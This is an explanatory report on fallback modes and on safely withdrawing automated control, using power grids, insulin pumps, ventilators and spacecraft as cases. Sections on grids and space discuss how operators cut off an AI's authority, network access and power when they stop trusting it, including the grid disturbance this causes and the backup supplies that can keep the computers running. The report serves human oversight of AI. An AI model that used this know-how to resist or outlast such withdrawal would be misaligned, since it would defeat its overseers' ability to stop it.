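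Some of the relays were badly set. Spain let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, while most of Europe stops at 420. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so plants could disconnect at a voltage that operators considered tolerable. Some relays tripped below that level, or tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable rules. Modern Power Systems reports that at Granada, the voltage on the transformer's 400 kV side was 417.9 kV when protection on its lower-voltage side tripped it.

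The expert panel found no single cause, and it had trouble getting data from several Spanish companies. Its simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so weak voltage control is the best-supported explanation. Badly set relays then helped the failure spread.

### Two cascades that need different remedies

Load shedding in Spain and Portugal operated as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its relays respond to low frequency, and the frequency fell sharply only in the last few seconds, after the voltage cascade was well under way. Cutting off customers also reduces the current in the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

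| | Britain, 2019 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What spread the failure | Falling frequency | Rising voltage |
| Effect of each generator that left | The frequency fell faster | The voltage rose further |
| Load shedding | Restored the balance | Acted on the wrong quantity, too late |
| More inertia | Would have slowed the fall | Would not have kept the two countries in step, according to the panel's simulations |
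| Outcome | About 4% of demand cut off for up to 45 minutes | Total blackout |

A protection scheme that works against a power shortage may be useless or even harmful when voltage is too high. The panel recommends that grid operators cover fast voltage changes in their emergency plans, switch shunt reactors automatically, and have generators respond to the voltage itself.

Recovery took most of a day. POWER Magazine reports that black starts failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m. Telephone failures slowed the work, as did solar plants that nobody could control, which came back on and upset small islands of supply. The panel wants operators to test black starts realistically every three years.

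### Data centres that leave together

A grid can also suddenly lose demand. The generators then speed up, which raises the frequency, and less current flows through the lines, which raises the voltage. On the 30,000 MVA example grid, losing 1,500 MW of demand would raise the frequency by 0.31 Hz per second.

On 10 July 2024, the grid lost that much demand in Northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, traces the event in its *Incident Review* to a failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line several times, as is normal, and caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

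The data centres disconnected themselves, without any action by the utility, because their backup systems are designed to keep the computers running through any disturbance. Batteries take over within a fraction of a second, and many of these systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count voltage dips, and after three within a minute they switch to backup power until a person reconnects them. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of data-centre load disconnected at that moment and did not return for hours.

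The grid coped easily. Its frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz because Virginia belongs to an interconnected system that covers most of eastern North America. Operators brought the voltage down from 7% above normal.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, in two waves. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure took out a 230 kV line, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. This pushed up the voltage, and another 1,099 MW disconnected in response. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, later gave a total of about 3,800 MW. This is slightly less than the sum of the two waves, perhaps because some load returned in between. Henry's *Large Load Risk*, written for Texas RE, the reliability body for Texas, gives a figure of roughly 3,000 MW, which probably covers only the first wave.

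In the second wave, data centres disconnected in the same way that generators had in Spain, with each disconnection raising the voltage and making the next more likely. The cascade stopped because the grid had enough margin to absorb the lost demand. PJM cut generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes. But the loss was about two and a half times the one in 2024, and further growth may produce larger ones. According to the Miami Herald, the Texas grid operator ERCOT identified four groups of large users that could each drop more than 5,000 MW under certain faults.

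### NERC's alert and the rules that followed

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about what it calls computational loads. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), which contains the draft, describes it as only the third Level 3 alert NERC has issued. The alert lists seven actions for grid companies. They should collect detailed data on each data centre, including the settings that make it disconnect and how fast its demand can rise or fall. They should also study how much load a fault could remove, test new data centres before they enter service, install fault recorders, and set up a way to send operating instructions to data centre operators.

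The alert required grid companies to report on their progress by 3 August but did not require them to take the actions. It also placed no requirements on the data centres, which NERC did not yet regulate. Data Center Frontier interprets the alert as an interim step towards formal standards. On 16 July, six days before the second Virginia event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write mandatory standards (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). The first set passed its final ballot in October. It would apply to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the federal regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

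PJM said in August that NERC's first set of requirements would not include minimum ride-through requirements, and that it expected those in 2027. Texas's regulator approved ride-through rules for data centres in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*), and they took effect on 1 August. Henry notes that the Texas rules also govern how quickly a data centre may restore its load after a disturbance.

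### Safe for each, unsafe for all

Data centres can be dangerous when they all disconnect from the grid at once, even if each would be harmless disconnecting alone, as with the robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan. An owner who examines a single site can't see this danger. Suppose a region has 100 data centres of 30 MW each, and each switches to backup power in one voltage dip out of 100. The grid loses an average of 30 MW of demand per dip, whether or not the data centres behave independently. But if they all have the same settings and experience the same dip, the grid loses nothing in 99 dips out of 100 and 3,000 MW in the other.

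Sites that share a design are more likely to disconnect together. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who designs power systems for data centres, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies made their sites trip together by reusing the same designs. In Savalia's view, no individual setting was wrong, but nobody had coordinated the settings.

Requiring equipment to ride through disturbances is the most direct remedy. Britain has a programme to replace the sensitive settings on its small generators, and after the 2019 outage E3C, the government's committee for energy emergencies, proposed speeding it up and perhaps widening it. The newer setting raises the trip threshold from 0.125 to 1 Hz per second. On the example grid, this raises the sudden loss needed to trip these generators from 600 MW to 4,800 MW. The requirement must stay within what the equipment can survive, or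 machines would break in exchange for a few more seconds of supply. Savalia concedes that some existing data centres can't ride through the dips the grid needs them to, and that others would need design changes that take years. A large on-site battery may help, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies has studied how a data centre with one could respond to repeated dips.

Staggered settings make units disconnect at different thresholds or after different delays, so a moderate disturbance disconnects only a few and reserves have time to act before the next group follows. Staggering does little against a disturbance severe enough to cross every threshold. The settings also have to suit the grid's equipment. In the Virginia event of 2024, there were never more than four voltage dips within a minute, so a counter set to disconnect a data centre on the fifth would have kept it connected.

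When disconnection is unavoidable, someone has to coordinate it. Load shedding has long worked this way, with engineers deciding beforehand which customers to disconnect at which grid frequency. It needs updating for grids with a lot of rooftop solar, because the main grid loses supply if a relay cuts off a substation that is sending it surplus solar power. POWER Magazine reports that the Iberian panel suggests blocking the relay in that case.

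### Switching off a large AI data centre

Cutting the power to a large AI data centre disturbs the grid. If a site drawing 1,000 MW disconnected all at once, the example grid's frequency would rise by 0.21 Hz per second. One such site should not bring down a large, healthy grid, since PJM absorbed a loss of demand nearly four times as large in July 2026. The danger is an order to disconnect many sites in one region, or a single site on a small or already strained grid.

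Opening the breaker may also fail to stop the AI. The data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid so that their computers could keep working, and diesel generators can run them as long as there is fuel. Anyone who wants to turn the computers off also has to disable the backup supply.

Ending the AI program causes a similar disturbance, because idle chips draw much less power. If thousands of them stop the same job together, the site's demand drops instantly even though every breaker stays closed. The site can avoid this by withdrawing the AI's authority before cutting its power. Cutting the AI's network connections and its access to outside equipment barely changes the site's demand, so this can happen immediately. The site operator can then end the program and keep the chips busy with meaningless calculations, or charge batteries, while demand comes down at an agreed rate. At 50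 MW per minute, a 1,000 MW site would reach zero in 20 minutes, which gives the grid operator time to turn down generators. The cooling should be shut off last, because the equipment stays hot.

If the computers have to stop faster than that, the grid operator needs a warning and a prepared response. Data centres and grid operators could agree on a normal ramp, an emergency ramp and the circumstances that justify an immediate cut. The two-way communication and ramp data in NERC's alert would provide part of what this agreement needs. Restarting also needs a ramp, because suddenly adding 1,000 MW of demand has the same effect on the frequency as losing a large power station.

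AI computing clusters can already reduce their power use in a controlled way on a small scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. The software slowed or paused jobs that could wait. The cluster was thousands of times smaller than a 1,000 MW site.

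### AI in grid control

Grid operators mostly use AI to forecast and to advise. Learned models predict demand, wind and sunshine, and operators use the predictions to decide how much reserve to hold. In 2025 California's grid operator planned to pilot a generative AI tool that searches equipment outage reports for those relevant to the control room. The fastest responses still come from conventional relays, which have fixed limits, and conventional governors, which open a turbine's valves when the frequency falls. AI controls equipment more directly at the edges of the grid, where software determines when fleets of batteries charge and discharge, and in data centres such as the one in Phoenix.

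Withdrawing a forecasting model is fairly harmless. Operators can return to an older method and hold more reserve to cover its larger errors, which costs money. An advisory tool is also easy to switch off if staff can still do the work without it.

Suppose one company's AI controls 2,000 MW of batteries, all discharging on a winter evening, when the grid operator stops trusting the AI and revokes its access. If the batteries are set to stop when they lose their commands, the grid loses 2,000 MW at once, and on the example grid the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in 2.4 seconds. If they are set to hold the last command, they will keep discharging at first but all run empty at about the same time.

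A better fallback divides the fleet into groups. With 20 groups of 100 MW, the operator could move one group to a fixed schedule every 30 seconds and complete the handover in 10 minutes. Even if a group stopped completely, the frequency would at first fall by only about 0.02 Hz per second. Throughout the handover, each battery's converter would keep responding to the frequency using a simple rule that doesn't depend on the AI. The groups, schedule and rule must be programmed into the converters in advance, because 2.4 seconds is too short to send new instructions to thousands of batteries.

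## Insulin pumps and ventilators that fall back to simpler settings

If the dosing algorithm in an automated insulin pump loses its sensor, the pump keeps delivering insulin at a rate fixed in advance. It can't simply stop, because people with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own and need some at all hours.

### The insulin loop

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can repeat this cycle every five minutes. It adjusts the basal rate, the continuous supply of background insulin, and adds larger single doses called boluses when glucose is high. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

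Too much insulin can push glucose below that range within an hour or two, and a severe low can cause seizures or unconsciousness. Without insulin, the body burns fat instead of sugar and produces acids. This condition, called ketoacidosis, can be fatal if untreated. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so their users have no long-acting reserve and can become ill within hours of an interruption. Suspending delivery is therefore safe only for a short time, such as while glucose recovers from a low.

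Switching off the algorithm also does nothing about insulin that is already in the body. Omnipod, another pump brand, estimates how much of a bolus is still active with a simple formula:

active insulin = dose × (D − t) / D

Here *D* is how long the insulin works and *t* is the time since the dose. If an algorithm wrongly gives 3 units that work for 3 hours, 2 units are still active an hour later. If a person's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, those 2 units will lower it by another 100 mg/dL, for example from 150 to a dangerous 50. Stopping the pump then offsets only part of the fall, so the person has to eat sugar.

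### What current pumps do when automation fails

The 780G falls back in stages.

| Stage | What starts it | What the pump delivers | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate within automatic mode | Missing or implausible sensor readings, 3 to 6 hours at minimum delivery, or 7 hours at maximum | A steady basal rate based on past deliveries, for up to 4 hours | Enter a finger-prick reading or restore the sensor |
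| Manual mode | 4 hours at the fixed rate, or the user turns off the sensor or the automation | The basal pattern that the user has programmed | Decide on all boluses, and fix the problem before returning to automatic mode |
| No delivery | A fault that the pump cannot correct | Nothing | Inject insulin by other means |

Time at a delivery limit counts as a warning because glucose isn't responding as the algorithm predicted. Seven hours at maximum delivery may mean the sensor readings are wrong or insulin is leaking before it reaches the body.

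The Omnipod 5 insulin pump enters a state called "Limited" after 20 minutes without sensor values. Normally, according to the *OmniPod 5 User Manual*, it can adjust its basal rate every five minutes around a learned baseline. In the limited state, it delivers the lower of that baseline and the user's programmed rate. This errs towards too little insulin, which usually does harm more slowly than too much.

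The 780G won't start automatic mode until the user has programmed a basal pattern, so a fallback always exists, but its settings may be wrong. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* notes that all existing closed-loop systems revert to the user's preset rate when they fail. If that rate is 1 unit an hour and the person needs only 0.7, the pump delivers 2.4 extra units over eight hours of sleep, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL in the example above. This error can go unnoticed for months while the algorithm compensates for it.

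Returning to automatic mode also requires care, because the algorithm needs an accurate estimate of how much insulin is active. After a complete reset, the 780G needs five hours to rebuild that estimate. The pump can't detect insulin that the user injected with a pen, so turning automation back on too soon could lead to an overdose.

### How often pumps leave automatic mode

Medtronic's current system leaves automatic mode about once a week or less. The most recent figures come from *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System* (Nally, Sherr and colleagues, 2026), which followed 222 people for about three months. The table compares them with figures from three other papers: *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, which covers 4,120 users; *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Medtronic's earlier pivotal trial; and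 *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, which covers an early system.

| Group | Time in automatic mode | Exits per week |
|---|---|---|
| Early system, children and adolescents | | 5.1 |
| Pivotal trial, adolescents and adults | Over 94% | 1.2 |
| 780G in everyday use | 94.1% | 0.9 |
| 780G with newest sensor, ages 7–17 | Over 93% | 0.9 |
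| 780G with newest sensor, adults | Over 96% | 0.6 |

Part of the improvement comes from rules that allow more time before the pump exits automated mode. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart* lists the reasons Medtronic's older 670G switched to manual mode. Of 1,194 exits, 30% followed prolonged high glucose and 28% followed too long at a delivery limit. The 670G allowed 4 hours at maximum delivery and then 1.5 hours at a fixed rate, while the 780G allows 7 hours and then 4 hours. MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature* no longer lists high glucose as a reason for an exit. This change is sensible because the old rule turned off the algorithm just when the user most needed help.

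Exit counts also leave out every sensor failure that the user fixes within four hours, so the first stage of the fallback must operate more often than the table suggests. In everyday use, people spent 5.9% of the week, about 10 hours, outside automatic mode. If the 0.9 exits per week accounted for all of that time, each lasted 11 hours on average, though a few users who left automation off for days could explain much of that.

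Only ten of the 222 participants in Nally and colleagues' study withdrew, six of them because of problems with the sensor, the pump or the tube that delivers the insulin. But all the participants had used a pump for at least six months beforehand, so people new to pumps may find the system harder to use.

### Taking over at night

About a quarter of the exits in the pivotal trial happened overnight. At 1.2 exits a week, that is roughly one night in every three weeks. The staged fallback suits a sleeping user fairly well. If the sensor fails at 1 a.m., the pump continues at its fixed rate until 5 a.m. and then switches to the programmed pattern, so the user keeps getting basal insulin without anyone having to wake up.

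But neither rate responds if glucose starts to fall. The pump's low-glucose alarm and its automatic suspension of insulin before a low use the same sensor as the algorithm, so a sensor failure disables all three. Tandem Diabetes' *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology* requires users to see or hear well enough to recognise alarms, but someone who can hear an alarm when awake may still sleep through it.

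Even experienced users can be slow to respond. One adult in the study by Nally and colleagues left an expired sensor in place for about 12 hours, developed ketoacidosis and needed emergency care. The researchers judged that the device was not responsible. In that study, automatic corrections supplied more than 20% of adults' insulin, a share the user has to deliver manually after an exit.

### Ventilators and automatic oxygen control

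*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes a ventilator's internal control loops, which hold a setting such as the oxygen concentration, from physiological loops, which measure the patient and change that setting. If the physiological loop stops receiving sensor readings, the internal loop can keep the ventilator running at a fixed setting until a nurse or doctor chooses a new one.

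Some ventilator modes only assist breaths that the patient starts. If the patient stops breathing, typically for about 20 seconds, the ventilator sounds an alarm and begins backup ventilation, delivering full breaths at a preset rate. If the ventilator itself fails, a valve opens to let in room air, which helps only patients who can breathe unaided. Staff have to disconnect the others from the machine and squeeze a bag to push air into their lungs. They have only minutes to do this, so an alarm is useful only if there is a bag at the bedside and someone trained to use it.

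Automatic oxygen control works well as long as its sensor works. Kaltsogianni, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Closed‐loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants*, randomly assigned 40 infants to automatic or manual control. Automatic control increased the time blood oxygen spent in the target range by 32%. The sensor, a light-based probe on the skin, tends to lose its signal when oxygen is low, which is when the infant most needs the controller.

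In *Pulse oximetry signal loss during hypoxic episodes in preterm infants*, Langanky, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) studied a ventilator that responded to a lost blood oxygen signal by returning to a backup oxygen level close to the infant's recent average. In 24 very premature infants, they found 76 prolonged episodes of low blood oxygen, and the signal dropped out in 50 of them. When it did, an infant who had been getting extra oxygen because of the episode received less before the episode was over. When the signal returned, blood oxygen was still below target in 90 of 102 cases and above it in only one.

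Infants spent a median of 62 seconds at dangerously low oxygen in episodes with signal loss and 43 seconds in the others. A longer episode gives the signal more time to drop out, so this difference doesn't establish that the fallback prolonged the episodes. The readings after each loss are stronger evidence, because they show that the infants nearly always still needed the extra oxygen. Langanky and colleagues suggest holding the raised level or increasing it slightly, and testing this in a clinical trial.

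### Holding the last value or returning to a preset

Whether to hold the last value depends partly on how long the patient's need lasts. Suppose that a patient needs more than usual when the signal is lost, and that this extra need fades exponentially with a time constant *τ*. After a time *t*, holding the last value gives too much by a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the original extra, and returning to the usual level gives too little by e^(−t/τ). Holding is closer to the true need as long as

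t < τ ln 2 ≈ 0.7τ

If an infant's extra need for oxygen fades with a time constant of two minutes, then for the first 83 seconds it is better to hold the last setting than to fall back to a simpler one. In the episodes that Langanky and colleagues studied, the signal was missing for a median of 51 seconds in total. If the extra need for insulin after a meal fades with a time constant of an hour, holding is better for about 42 minutes, but a sensor's signal can be missing all night.

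It also matters whether the excess accumulates. Blood oxygen falls soon after somebody lowers the setting, although repeated excess can damage a premature infant's eyes. Insulin builds up, and a pump that held 3 units an hour for four hours when the person needed 1 unit an hour would deliver 8 units too many. In the earlier example, that would be enough to lower glucose by 400 mg/dL, which could be fatal. A preset basal rate is therefore better for any long interruption.

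Holding the last setting is also wrong if that setting relies on something the patient has stopped doing. A ventilator that only assists breaths would deliver none to a patient who no longer starts any.

### What regulators ask of a fallback mode

IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for controllers that adjust treatment using measurements from the patient. It defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, adopts this definition in its 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. Such fault detection can miss an algorithm that keeps running but gives bad doses, so a person also needs a way to start the fallback.

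The guidance recommends that manufacturers follow the standard and describe every fallback mode when they apply for approval. In one of its examples, a device that loses its sensor keeps delivering a drug at a predetermined level and notifies the user. The notice should explain why the mode changed and how to fix the problem, and include the patient's recent vital signs and the amount of drug already given. Before automatic mode resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime.

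In its guidance, the FDA says manufacturers should consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need to take over, and should verify that users can do it. The FDA also warns that automation can hide a patient's decline. A ventilator that keeps raising the oxygen can hold the patient's blood-oxygen reading steady while the lungs get worse, so no alarm sounds. A nurse who then takes over has a sicker patient than the readings indicated.

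These recommendations are not legally binding, and the guidance contains no specific advice on machine learning. The agency asks manufacturers to discuss their plans with it and to describe how they trained and tested a learned algorithm.

### Learned dosing controllers

Most safeguards in recent research on learned controllers limit individual doses. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to plan doses for virtual patients, then a fixed safety layer to keep each dose within programmed bounds. The controller in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) runs a statistical safety check on every dose. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a controller by Marchetti and colleagues that suspends insulin when glucose is low.

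Such limits reduce the harm from a bad command, but they don't determine what the pump should deliver after somebody withdraws the controller. In the simulated setup in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned policy recommends only boluses and snacks, while the simulator supplies basal insulin separately every minute. Withdrawing the policy would therefore leave the basal supply running.

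Learned controllers have also reached small human trials. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a trial in which a neural network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the conventional algorithm, and used a sixth of the computation. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that Pryor and colleagues then tested a much smaller network in six adults for a week. This network needed 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, and 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's.

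A conventional algorithm that gives nearly the same doses would be a natural fallback for such a network, at least while the sensor works. But a small network is attractive mainly because it fits on a cheap pump with little memory, which may have no room for the larger conventional algorithm. The pump would then have to fall back to a preset basal rate, which needs almost no memory but does not respond to glucose.

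## Spacecraft that put themselves into safe mode

Nobody can reach a probe near Mars or Pluto to repair it, and radio commands take minutes or hours to arrive. Engineers therefore program such spacecraft to enter safe mode by themselves when something goes wrong. Safe mode is a state of reduced operation that keeps the spacecraft working until controllers on the ground can act.

### Why a command from Earth comes too late

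Suppose that a fault will do permanent damage after a time *H*. If a radio signal takes a time *L* to travel each way, and controllers need a time *D* to decide what to do, they can save the spacecraft only if

2L + D < H

In July 2015 the New Horizons probe was almost 3 billion miles (4.8 billion km) from Earth, and NASA put the round trip for signals at nine hours. Even if controllers knew the remedy for a fault immediately, they could not prevent damage it caused in less time than that.

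A battery can run down much faster. When the Juno probe passed through Earth's shadow in October 2013 on its way to Jupiter, its battery charge fell from 50% to 46% in about 20 minutes, according to slides from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2017). At that rate it would fall within an hour to 38%, the level the teams understood to trigger safe mode. A message to Jupiter and back takes at least 65 minutes. Juno entered safe mode during this pass anyway, so the setting on board apparently did not match the teams' figure.

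A leaking thruster leaves even less time, because it can quickly set a spacecraft spinning. *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver* (Cannon, Berg and colleagues) describes a NASA lunar orbiter whose flight software automatically closed the thruster valves if it detected a leak.

### What happens in safe mode

The details and the order vary between spacecraft, but a typical sequence has five steps:

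1. The onboard software detects a fault. On LADEE, a program compared sensor readings with fixed limits and started a stored set of commands when a reading crossed one.
2. The computer cancels the sequence of commands it was carrying out. It may also restart or hand over to a backup computer.
3. It switches off the scientific instruments and other equipment that the spacecraft doesn't need to survive.
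4. It turns the solar panels towards the Sun, if the spacecraft has any.
5. It points an antenna at Earth, reports its condition and waits for instructions.

The second step takes control away from whoever wrote the cancelled sequence, whether engineers or an AI model. The spacecraft does not resume any part of the old plan until controllers send new commands.

Safe mode is an active state in which a core controller has to keep finding the Sun, turning the spacecraft, charging the battery and running the heaters. On LADEE, a watchdog normally restarted the whole processor if the software for safe mode or temperature control stopped responding. The manoeuvring can also push a spacecraft off course. In *Low-Thrust Approach and Gravitational Capture at Mercury*, Jehn, Campagnola and colleagues allowed for each safe mode to change the spacecraft's velocity by 0.5 metres per second in an unknown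 direction, which would put it 43 km off course after a day.

The fault protection can itself fail. Starfish Space lost contact with its Otter satellite in November 2026. *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission* (Boyle, 2026) attributes the end of the mission to a glitch in the fault protection system.

Juno's safe mode has a better record. The spacecraft entered it twice in April 2025, during its 71st close pass of Jupiter, probably because of radiation near the planet. JPL's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* says that safe mode worked as designed both times. Juno had entered it unexpectedly only twice before in almost nine years at Jupiter.

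### When contact is lost

If a spacecraft's receiver fails, commands from Earth can't reach it, even if everything else on board works. Many spacecraft therefore carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the computer responds as if the receiver has failed by switching to backup radio equipment, entering safe mode, or both. The timer must be set for longer than any planned gap in communication, or it could run out just because a ground station was busy.

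Other fallbacks run on a schedule. In July 2023 controllers accidentally sent Voyager 2 a command that turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. They restored contact in August with an unusually powerful transmission. If that had failed, the probe would have realigned its antenna in October, as it was programmed to do several times a year.

A partial loss of contact may need only a partial fallback. In November 2026, faults disabled both radios that the Perseverance rover uses to relay data through Mars orbiters. Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026) reports that the rover paused its science and communicated directly with Earth instead. The Mars Odyssey orbiter's instruments were also off while engineers tested a stalled reaction wheel, a wheel that spins to turn the spacecraft.

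### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

On 4 July 2015, controllers lost the signal from New Horizons, which was due to fly past Pluto on 14 July. Two days later, mission managers explained that storing the flyby commands in permanent memory while compressing earlier observations had overloaded the main computer's processor (Lakdawalla, 2015, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*). The spacecraft responded by switching to its backup computer and entering safe mode. NASA called the cause a timing flaw in the command sequence and found no fault in the hardware or software.

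Controllers on Earth lost the signal four and a half hours after the event. They knew that the backup computer would need about an hour to start transmitting, and they found its signal when expected. They then loaded the flyby commands onto the main computer and gave up the remaining early observations to concentrate on the recovery. Science was due to resume on 7 July. The mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, but none of those 30 was essential to its main goals.

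The same response during the flyby would have ruined it. New Horizons passed Pluto at about 14 km per second, so it covered roughly 450,000 km in the time one exchange with Earth took. Its closest approach was only 12,500 km from the surface. For the flyby, engineers therefore put the spacecraft into an "encounter mode" that excluded safe mode. If the computer failed, it would restart and rejoin the planned sequence after about 7 minutes. The planners also scheduled every top-priority observation twice, at least that far apart, so that one restart could not spoil both.

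### Burns that must not stop

A spacecraft arriving at a planet or moon usually has to fire its engine to slow down, or it will fly past. Safe mode would stop the burn or point the engine the wrong way. Lakdawalla (2013) notes that mission teams disable fault protection for such burns but leave it on when a spacecraft swings past a planet. Juno's safe mode during such a flyby in 2013 had no effect on its path to Jupiter.

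On 6 October 2013, LADEE had to brake for about four minutes so that the Moon's gravity could capture it. Starting late would have used up fuel the mission needed for its scientific work.

| Delay to the burn | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Meets most science objectives |
| 10 minutes | Meets many objectives, but not full success |
| 15 minutes | Meets only the minimum objectives |
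| 20 minutes or more | Meets none |

Cannon and colleagues explain that the spacecraft's normal automatic responses to faults would have delayed or prevented the burn, so the team set most of them beforehand to report faults without acting on them. They even disabled the automatic closing of leaking thruster valves, since a false alarm could have been as harmful as a leak. The software normally abandoned a burn if the spacecraft pointed more than 10 degrees off target, and the team raised that limit to 180 degrees, which in effect removed it.

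The computer could still restart by itself, and its normal start-up script led to safe mode. The team wrote a replacement script that switched on the necessary equipment and turned the spacecraft to the correct angle for the burn. A controller could then start the engine with one command. The team kept the replacement in a separate copy of the software so that a mistake in it could not damage the version LADEE would need for the rest of its mission.

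Controllers had five signals for judging whether the burn had failed to start or stopped early. They would act only if at least four indicated a failure, because interrupting a good burn because of a faulty sensor would have been disastrous. They would then apply every likely remedy in turn, such as resetting a circuit breaker and switching to a spare valve coil, without first finding out which one was needed, since diagnosis would have taken longer than the repairs.

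The burn went perfectly, so these procedures have succeeded only in rehearsals. They also relied on people as the fallback much of the time, which was possible because a signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second.

Controllers on Earth cannot intervene while a spacecraft is landing on a distant planet. A descent to the surface of Mars takes about seven minutes, often less than the time a signal needs to reach Earth. The lander also cannot pause in the thin atmosphere, so if equipment fails, its computer has to continue the landing with whatever still works.

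### BepiColombo's second chances

Designers can also choose a path on which a failed burn does not lose the mission. Jehn and colleagues did this in an early study for BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission to Mercury. They considered an ordinary braking burn a single point of failure, so they proposed a slow approach on which the gravity of the Sun and Mercury would hold the spacecraft near the planet for a while, even without a burn. In their simulation, a spacecraft whose burn failed circled Mercury five times before escaping. With a correction of about 1 metre per second, it had another good opportunity to brake after 11 days. The change of approach left the total thrust needed for the long journey to Mercury almost the same.

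BepiColombo used this type of approach on 21 November 2026 and needed the margin. Its thrusters were due to fire for 37 minutes while it was out of contact. When the signal returned, controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode. The burn had ended early, after 77% of the planned change in speed, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*. GeekRadar's *BepiColombo’s braking burn fell short. Its new orbit takes 17 hours longer* (2026) says that engineers traced the problem to software that helps point the spacecraft and control its thrusters. The European Space Agency's *Latest updates* (2026) leaves open whether safe mode cut the burn short or followed it.

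About five and a half hours after the burn began, controllers confirmed that Mercury had captured the spacecraft (Emily B, 2026, *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*). Each orbit took 75 hours instead of the planned 58, which by Kepler's third law makes the orbit about 19% larger. ESA adapted the later burns to the new orbit without adding any.

In runtime assurance terms, the slow approach enlarged the recoverable set. LADEE's team had to prevent a stop, while BepiColombo's team could tolerate one and take hours to work out what had happened. The slow approach is better where it is physically possible, because it also covers faults nobody has anticipated.

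### AI planners in space

In May 1999, NASA gave control of the Deep Space 1 probe to Remote Agent, an AI planner that ran on board. During its first test, two parts of the software got stuck waiting for each other, and the program failed to switch off the engine on time. Controllers ended the test and returned the probe to its ordinary flight software. They repeated the experiment successfully a few days later.

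Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, has had a more limited role on Mars. It planned the routes that the Perseverance rover followed on 8 and 10 December 2025. Particle.news' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude* gives their lengths as 210 and 246 metres. According to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the AI used images and slope data from orbit to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It then plotted a path as a series of waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions.

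Three checks stood between this plan and the wheels:

- **Simulation.** Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 variables, as *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports.
- **Human review.** Particle.news says that engineers examined the commands and adjusted them slightly before sending them.
- **Onboard navigation.** The rover mapped the ground ahead with its own cameras and chose its own path between the waypoints.

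Claude planned the drives on Earth beforehand and never controlled the rover directly. If engineers had stopped trusting Claude, they could have discarded its plan and written another while the rover stood still. The drives are good evidence that a general-purpose model can write a usable plan for a machine on another planet, but little evidence about how to withdraw an AI that is steering a spacecraft in real time. Two successful drives are also too few to measure how often the checks would miss a dangerous route.

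### What other remote machines can borrow

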